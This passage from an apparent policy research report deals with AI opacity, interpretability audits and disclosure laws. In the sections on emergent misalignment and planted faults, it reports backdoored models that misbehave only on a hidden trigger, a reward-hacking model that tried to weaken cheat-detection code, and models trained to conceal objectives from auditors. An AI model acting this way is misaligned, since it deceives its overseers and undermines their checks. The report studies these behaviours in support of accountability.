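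The controls suggest that insecure code alone does not cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the change did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. It attributes the change to erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The model gave harmful answers to the selected questions about half of the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would almost certainly have approved the model, and it would have worked normally for ordinary users. This is the purest example of model opacity in the report so far, because a company could publish the model and every test result without anyone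 noticing the problem.

Later experiments made the effect stronger and more realistic. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and similar data. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a very small model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. They taught a model about ways to cheat on such tasks, then rewarded the cheating during training. The model then also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

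#### Traits hidden in numbers

The second result, subliminal learning, is stranger because the training data can look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a correctly formatted number and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

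A harmful trait can pass to another model in the same way. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of the test questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly depends on the teacher and student starting from the same learned numbers, and the mathematics shows why. Let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and *s* the change in the student after one small step of training on the teacher's outputs. If training minimizes the squared difference between their outputs, then approximately:

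*d* · *s* = step size × (difference between their outputs)²

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. The right side is a square, so it cannot be negative, whatever the outputs are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student toward the rest of the teacher's behavior. The proof covers only very small steps, and only when the student and teacher start out identical. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that the transfer is fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

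Releasing the training data would not reveal such a trait, since a reader would see only numbers. A record of which model generated the numbers would be more useful. It could shorten the delay by showing developers which student models to retest, but only after someone discovered the fault in the teacher model.

Both are laboratory results, and no one has traced a public harm to either effect. The nearest public case is GPT-4o's sycophancy, which users noticed within days. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviors in models to see whether auditors can find them. This tests interpretability better than a case that someone has already explained.

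### Is opacity always somebody's choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Before an organization uses a system, someone decides that it is fit for its purpose. Outsiders can ask who made that decision, what evidence they had, which alternatives they rejected and how they checked the results. Kroll calls it malpractice for an organization to use a system without good answers to these questions. He thinks claims of inscrutability draw attention away from the people in charge. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg are similarly skeptical of organizations that keep scoring rules secret for fear that people will game them.

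This fits most of the cases so far. Michigan did not need to understand how MiDAS worked to know that nobody had checked its fraud findings, and the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could have asked how it performed on their own patients. Kroll also warns that explanations can make matters worse. A system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people who already trust computers may then be even less likely to question the answer.

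Rudin thinks the type of model is a choice too. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least for data with meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because it helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions.

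She also rejects the common compromise of keeping the complicated model and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the original, it could replace the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and people don't know which. Maps of important image regions have a related weakness. In one of her examples, the maps for why a photo might show a husky and why it might show a flute look almost the same. DeGrave and colleagues tested their explanation, instead of assuming it was right, by altering the X-rays and measuring what happened.

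The pneumonia study supports Rudin, since the readable model was at least as accurate as the complicated ones it was compared with. Epic's sepsis model supports her less, because the tree-based second version did clearly better than the simple formula, although training it on each hospital's own patients may explain much of the improvement. For tables of medical or court data, it seems reasonable to require developers to show that they tried a readable model first.

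Rudin's argument doesn't extend to language models. Nobody knows how to build a readable model that can summarize a contract, write software and answer questions about a rash. Rudin thinks some interpretability can be built into image networks without losing accuracy, but that is far from making every step of a general-purpose chatbot readable. A company can still decide not to use a language model, but no transparent version is available if it does.

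Kroll's argument has a different gap, because tests of fitness can miss rare behavior. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (with 95 percent confidence). At that rate, if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be about 150,000 failures every week. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, so it doesn't cover a trigger phrase that no tester tried, or harmful answers about politics from a model tested only on code.

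Kroll could reply that a company without enough evidence should not have judged the model fit for use. That is a good argument about who is to blame, but it doesn't help anyone recognize the harm sooner, because the company can't disclose evidence that nobody has. His claim that designers consider the behavior of anything they build is also hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers who discovered it.

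In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) worries that engineers may not be able to learn from a language model's failures as they do from plane crashes, where they work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. They may find the output that led to a disaster without being able to say confidently what produced it, so the next model may fail in the same way. He adds that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. That seems too strong, since people could explain much of the Hugging Face break-in from the agents' transcripts. But the dispute over why the agents went there supports his point about causes. One reader replied to Schliesser that people can explore odd behavior by writing more test questions. This works well once someone has seen the behavior.

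### When are outcome data enough?

Doctors have long used treatments they can't fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and still don't know exactly why lithium steadies moods. Theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that regulators should care more about whether careful studies show that a system is accurate and useful than about whether anyone can explain it.

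Drugs also show that people can recognize harm without an explanation. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it in 1961 after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were harmed before doctors made that connection. Scientists did not identify the main protein the drug acts on until 2010.

London's comparison works best when outcomes follow soon, are frequent enough to count, and can be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Epic's sepsis alerts and MiDAS's fraud findings met these conditions well enough. An organization with good outcome data on such systems can do without a readable model.

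The comparison is weaker for the asthma rule, because the data came from patients who had received the treatment that the model might have taken away. A randomized trial would have solved that problem, but even a good trial's overall result can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 patients follow the model's advice, including 400 with asthma. On the earlier invented numbers, sending those 400 home would cause 60 extra deaths. If the model prevented 80 deaths among the other patients, the trial would show 20 fewer deaths overall, and the model would look like a success. To find the harm, researchers would have to compare the patients with asthma separately, and they knew to check that group because they could read the rule.

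If a behavior appears only after a rare trigger, there may be no outcomes to study until someone uses the trigger. Chatbot providers also seldom learn what happened to users after a conversation. People use the same chatbot for tax returns, homework and grief, whereas regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. A drug's molecule also stays the same, while a company may replace a chatbot's model within months, before anyone has finished studying what the old one did.

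## What can interpretability reveal, and to whom?

When outcomes are missing or too rare to count, people can still study the model itself. They can choose a model simple enough to read, add explanations to a model they can't read, or analyze the numbers inside a neural network as it runs.

### How the methods work

A readable model, such as the French benefits score or Caruana's pneumonia model, is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be wrong about how the model works.

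Added explanations work on any model that accepts test cases. One kind, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. LIME, a common version, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the closest copies the most weight. For a loan applicant, the formula might indicate that her short employment history mattered a lot and her age hardly at all. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $3,000 more. The journalists in Rotterdam used the same idea when they changed everyone's recorded sex and compared the scores.

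As Rudin warned, an added explanation can be wrong. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) used explanations of denied loan applications to predict a model's other decisions. On three credit datasets, LIME's explanations wrongly predicted denial for 20, 16 and 3 percent of the applicants the model would have approved. This test is a little strict, since LIME is designed to describe one case and others very close to it, but an applicant may well take such an explanation for a general rule.

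Analyzing a network's internals requires its learned numbers, or weights. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every word or part of a word into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers have several tools for making sense of these:

| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Converts activations from a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last |
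| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into a few recurring patterns, which another model labels in words |
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations |
| Steering | Adds numbers to the activations to push the model toward honesty, for example, so that people can compare its responses |
| Gradient attribution | Calculates how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly |

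A sparse autoencoder, for example, approximates each list of activations as a sum:

activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

One interpretability method uses a very large set of patterns, only a few of which are active for any one word. If a pattern is strongly active whenever a text is about AI regulation, researchers can label it and look for it elsewhere.

### A readable model can stay secret

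Zhong, Chen and Rudin accept that many companies will keep readable models secret so that competitors can't copy them. Lenders in the United States still have to give reasons when they deny an application, so the researchers designed a way to give true reasons that reveal as little of the model as possible.

Suppose a lender's model denies everyone with an income under $5,000. A 19-year-old with a lower income applies, and the lender tells her that it denies people who earn under $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it hides that the model also denies older people with the same income. The researchers' algorithm chooses extra conditions, like the age limit here, so that the explanation covers as few people as possible.

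They call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that led to the denial, even if it adds others. They argue that the lender could have split its rule into one for younger and one for older applicants without changing the model's decisions. That is correct, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that it would help to try again when she turns 21.

The researchers tested their method against a simulated competitor that submitted up to 2,000 invented applications and trained a copy of the model on the answers. On two of the three datasets, the copy was usually less accurate when the lender padded its explanations than when it gave the bare rule. In some tests, the padded explanations helped the competitor hardly more than no explanation. A journalist who tried to reconstruct a discriminatory rule from denial letters would face much the same difficulty.

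### Searching for planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so researchers usually test these tools on faults they have planted.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the systems that rate responses during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among several techniques available. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which patterns were active. But four teams and one model are too few to show how much the internal tools contributed, and the teams can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

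Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3, a model whose weights Meta has released, one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing, which made 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

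With chat alone, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of runs. The best result, 58 percent, came from a tool that did not use the model's internals. In this tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the model under investigation continued them without the usual chat format. With honesty steering, the agent succeeded in only 22.3 percent of runs, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on those.

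The internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, where the average success rate rose from 40 to 47 percent. On models with the stronger training, it fell by about 4 points. The tools made a much larger difference in detecting one model's opposition to AI regulation. The agent detected it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed patterns related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only prompts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

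#### When a model explains itself falsely

Tools that examine a model's internals should be most useful when the model gives a false account of its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might use two of ten listed facts about a car to decide whether to buy it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and others to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and predicted 90 others.

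| Correct predictions, by what the agent saw besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when the explanations were true. When they were not, the gradient method gave a modest advantage and the sparse autoencoder gave none. The logit lens and a method that traces circuits through the network did not reliably help.

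Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. Each tool gave every fact an importance score. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for 56 percent of the variation in scores from the best gradient method, but only 2 percent of the variation in scores from the logit lens. A network has to represent a car's color to read the description, even if its rule ignores color.

Some of the failures may be due to the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting the rules had damaged the *Pando* models. The models scored only 86 percent as high as the original model on conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. When the researchers retrained 80 of the models by a different method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most, so the earlier test may have underrated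 it.

#### Planted medical biases

Wang and colleagues also planted faults that resemble the harms in hospitals and welfare offices. They trained versions of a smaller Llama model to favor diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients more aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers and then questioned the model.

The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three internal tools in the study helped it with race, but honesty steering lowered its score on age by about 0.2 on a five-point scale. Even without internal tools, the auditor did much better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Someone who already suspected one of these biases could test for it without access to the model's weights, for example by changing the patient's race in a question and comparing the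 answers. The internal tools would be most valuable for a bias that nobody had thought to check.

### Are natural faults harder to find?

Deliberately training a fault into a model can leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would not. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model to guard a secret word made tools for inspecting its internals look unrealistically effective. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares models' weights before and after such training and finds that the changes in behavior are concentrated along one main direction, which makes them easier to isolate.

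To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to give small models a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and made sure each version showed it about equally often. The internal tools still did far better on some versions than on others. When a second model learned the quirk from the first one's responses, activation oracles revealed it 16 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for models that learned it directly. The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, and many commercial models have no obvious equivalent.

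*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that nobody had planted. The researchers collected unexpected responses from ordinary models, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the causes. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly claimed that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", and these names apparently caused the error. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the same error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

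The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Its predictions did not improve when it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The written descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

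This helps explain why planted faults are easier to find. An investigator can look for a topic that doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing stood out.

The result does not rule out internal tools for harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues could check the answers only because editing the prompt revealed the cause, which also made an internal tool unnecessary. They argue that failure on such cases is still a bad sign for cases where nobody can check the answer.

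### Who can look inside?

Researchers outside the companies could run many of these tests because the weights of models such as Llama and Gemma are public. For a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access can examine the model's internals. The developer also usually decides who learns the results.

Anthropic publishes some interpretability results in system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and Mythos 5 from June 2026. Anthropic used internal tools to look for things the models had not written down, such as awareness that they were being tested or reasoning about how someone would grade them. Transcripts can't settle whether these were present, but there are also no known right answers to check the results against, and most of the examples come with warnings about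 how far to trust the tools. Readers can't repeat the analysis without the model weights.

Internal tools can also help developers find the cause of a visible fault. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. A tool that describes activations pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in this and three other published cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. An outsider could have made the same guess, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

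Three of the four researchers who made that criticism work at Anthropic, so it is not fully independent. But Szablewski and colleagues, who do not work there, also doubt that current methods are reliable and think they may be of limited use on commercial models.

Outsiders who can send prompts to a closed model can change one detail in a prompt and compare the responses. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 each. Comparing responses shows what affects the model's behavior, but not how the network produces that behavior.

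### Which harms could these methods have exposed sooner?

Interpretability would have done little to shorten the delays over Robodebt, the French score, MiDAS or Epic's sepsis model. The first two had readable formulas, and a model's internals don't record whether a claimant had committed fraud or a patient later developed sepsis. In Rotterdam, the city could have found the bias without interpretability methods by running its own unused script.

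As with the asthma rule, looking inside an X-ray network might reveal in time that it relies on chest tubes. Facebook staff who could interpret the models that predicted comments might have foreseen the effects of the 2018 feed change perhaps a year earlier, though the public would still have had to wait. Detecting GPT-4o's sycophancy probably didn't require internal tools, since the agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' study reliably found flattery through ordinary chat.

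Interpretability tools are more promising for detecting when chatbots encourage delusions late in a long conversation. If developers could tell from the activations that a model had begun to go along with a user's delusion, they could search for such conversations before release and watch for them afterwards. The 2026 tests give little reason to think current tools could do this reliably.

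## Do disclosure and reporting laws bring harms to light sooner?

Laws can require companies and agencies to share evidence they would otherwise keep to themselves. But each kind of law addresses a different gap in what is disclosed, and the information often goes to someone other than the public.

| Legal duty | Gap it can fill | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish documentation | Proprietary secrecy | The public |
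| Explain decisions | Proprietary secrecy | The person affected |
| Keep logs | Absent logging | The organization itself, and authorities that ask |
| Report incidents | Internal knowledge that stays internal | Usually a government agency |
| Commission an independent audit | Missing data access | The organization, and the public if the law requires publication |

If a company reports an incident to an agency that keeps the report confidential, the agency may prevent further harm, but the public still won't know about it.

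### What the law requires in late 2026

#### Logs and incident reports in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies and agencies that control the logs must keep them for at least six months.

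The logging duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for products. Systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency with an old, unchanged scoring system could therefore go almost four more years without the required logs.

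Six months is also short compared with many recognition lags. The lag for MiDAS was 28 months, so under a six-month rule Michigan could have deleted the logs from the system's first year well before the state auditor's figures came out. Other laws may require an agency to keep its records longer.

The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other cases. The postponement does not mention this duty, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers can probably argue that the duty doesn't cover any system yet.

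The reports go to a national authority or, for some systems, to the EU's AI Office, for example when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The rules don't require either body to publish the reports. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including any fines, but those come at the end of an investigation.

The July amendment also removed some public information. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk category must still register it in an EU database, but the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons, though authorities can ask for them. Bodies that enforce equality law must request documents through the authority that supervises the market, unless another law lets them ask the company directly. That authority must respond without undue delay, but the extra step still takes time.

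#### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing. Companies that are required to publish can still write very general statements, as the study of companies' securities filings found.

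Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without identifying details.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers four kinds of event:

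- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

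Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the breach of Australia's Medicare portal seems to fit the first three. The fourth might cover the Hugging Face attack, because some agents disguised their steps, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Even if the law had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California, not to the Australian government.

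New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to the governor's announcement. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier models.

These deadlines can speed up only the reporting of what a company already knows. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit starting when OpenAI's security team had documented the breach would have moved the notice from September 10 to August 27. It would not have shortened the delay of several weeks before that, when no one read the record.

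Slow harms are even harder for reporting laws to cover. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so a discriminatory benefits score could qualify. But Rotterdam never ran the script that would have revealed its model's bias, so for years it would have had nothing to report. Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, which are dangerous events that hurt nobody.

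#### A right to an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer in Austria was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how her data had actually produced an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of the assessment, which was made by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but that explaining how different data about her would have changed the result might be.

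The court also limited companies' ability to refuse disclosure by citing trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Explaining a loan refusal to a customer can expose an error in her file. But if she learns that she needed €200 more in monthly income, she still won't know whether other groups needed less. Customers could compare their explanations to look for such a pattern, but Zhong, Chen and Rudin showed that lenders can give true explanations that reveal very little of the model.

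The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* raises a related concern that explanations for individuals are replacing information the public needs to govern these systems. Companies can often explain single decisions without revealing their trade secrets, so a right to explanation is easier for them to accept than public disclosure. A law could require both, since they serve different purposes.

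### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must post the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor compares how often people in different groups get through. Suppose a tool passes 50 of every 100 men to the next round and 35 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is:

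35 / 50 = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

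The employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on record might have had no such tool, an exempt tool, or a bad result it did not want to post, or the students might have missed the web page. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

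Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fairly even-handed, but employers with bad results also have good reason not to post them. The maximum penalty for each violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more than the penalty.

The law binds employers but not the vendors from whom most of them lease their tools. Employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, so they lack the data to test the tool on their own applicants.

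In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

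The city had also received only two complaints in two years, and only three of investigators' 12 test calls to its complaint line reached the right place. Better routing would help, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most to identify violations when employers had disclosed nothing.

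The law may still have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the rules. Dropping a biased tool would protect applicants from it, but the human screeners who replace it may also be biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

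A central register would remove some of the uncertainty. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it had no covered tool, a missing entry would be a violation that anyone could see. The city could then check a random sample of the statements.

### The crash-reporting order

The United States has had more success with cars. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which a self-driving system or advanced driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency publishes much of the data.

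Before the order, nobody had a national count of such crashes. The agency's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving self-driving systems. Investigators could examine these cases without waiting for press coverage or a lawsuit. The order also gave the agency grounds to punish Cruise for its incomplete reports.

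But the counts are hard to compare. Tesla's 273 crashes made up 70 percent of the driver-assistance total, which could mean that its system was dangerous, that its customers used it more, or that Tesla knew about more of its crashes. Its cars send data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The agency warned readers about this and did not publish the miles driven with each system. Without those miles, nobody can calculate a crash rate:

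crash rate = crashes / miles driven with the system on

Suppose company A reports 200 crashes in 400 million miles and company B reports 20 in 20 million. A has ten times as many crashes but half the crash rate. If B learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is four times A's. A reporting duty of this kind can make the company with the best records look the most dangerous.

Even Tesla's records are incomplete. When the agency closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

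Some reports were also late or redacted. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. For years, the company had its crash descriptions redacted from the public data as confidential business information, so a reader could learn that a Tesla had hit something on a certain road, but not what the car had been doing. The most useful records were also the hardest to get in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash.

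In June 2025, the agency relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Four extra days hardly matter when finding a pattern takes several months of reports. Consistent mileage figures and readable descriptions would help far more than faster reporting.

### Published documents that leave out the outcomes

Canada publishes more about its visa system than most governments do about theirs, but applicants still can't find out what they want to know. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the system that sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by complexity. The system can also approve eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse an application. Its model is a decision tree. Outside reviewers had suggested trying more complex models, but the government kept the decision tree, partly because people can explain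 it.

The government published the outside review and an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which need a long written answer. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate. It mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of staff overriding the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these are not public. It gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses or how the sorting affects the outcome.

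Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5 percent of which were in groups for temporary visas. In these posts, applicants tried to guess how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and why officers had refused people. One person described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover, but whose refusal letter said he had too little money for his trip. Others tried to work out their own waiting times from the official estimate, which one user said had risen from about 210 to more than 390 days.

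People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and the study doesn't show that the sorting system harmed anyone. Officers make the refusals, and according to the assessment they don't see the system's rules or its analysis. The man with the layover may therefore have had a problem with an officer rather than the algorithm, but he can't find out from the published documents. A researcher also couldn't use them to check whether the system makes people from some countries wait longer, because that would require waiting times and results for each group.

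Companies that build general-purpose models have a similar gap in their disclosures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, scores them out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the criteria. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

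The companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Information about use and effects would help outsiders most in recognizing harms like those linked to chatbots. The index is voluntary, and the fall in scores suggests that public scores alone do not keep companies open. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company gets credit for disclosing information whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

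### How strong are the reasons for secrecy?

Companies and agencies usually defend secrecy by citing competition, the risk that people will game the system, or security. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the first two in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They treat whoever makes an automated decision as an agent of the public, much as a manager is an agent of a company's owners. Agents have their own interests, and secrecy can hide when they serve those interests instead of the public's. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that courts and regulators should not accept claims about gaming or trade secrets at face value.

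The best argument for trade secrets is that companies won't pay to develop new systems that competitors can copy. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument in some markets but think it often fails for decision systems. An agency that builds its own score, as the CNAF did, has no competitors and has already paid for the work with public money. When a government orders a custom system, the vendor can include the cost of development in its price. The argument is stronger for a standard product sold to many customers, such as Epic's sepsis model.

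Trade secrets normally last for a limited time because competitors can take a product apart and learn how it works. They can't do this with a score that a company calculates on its own computers, so the method may stay secret much longer than the company needs to recover its costs.

In the United States, a system that the government buys from a vendor can also fall outside public records laws. According to the Knight Institute's essay, the federal law covers only records that an agency controls, and courts have often interpreted this to exclude licensed technology. Nearly half of the 157 federal uses of AI in one survey involved commercial vendors. The essay proposes that governments make data sharing a condition of their contracts, which would settle access before a vendor could claim secrecy.

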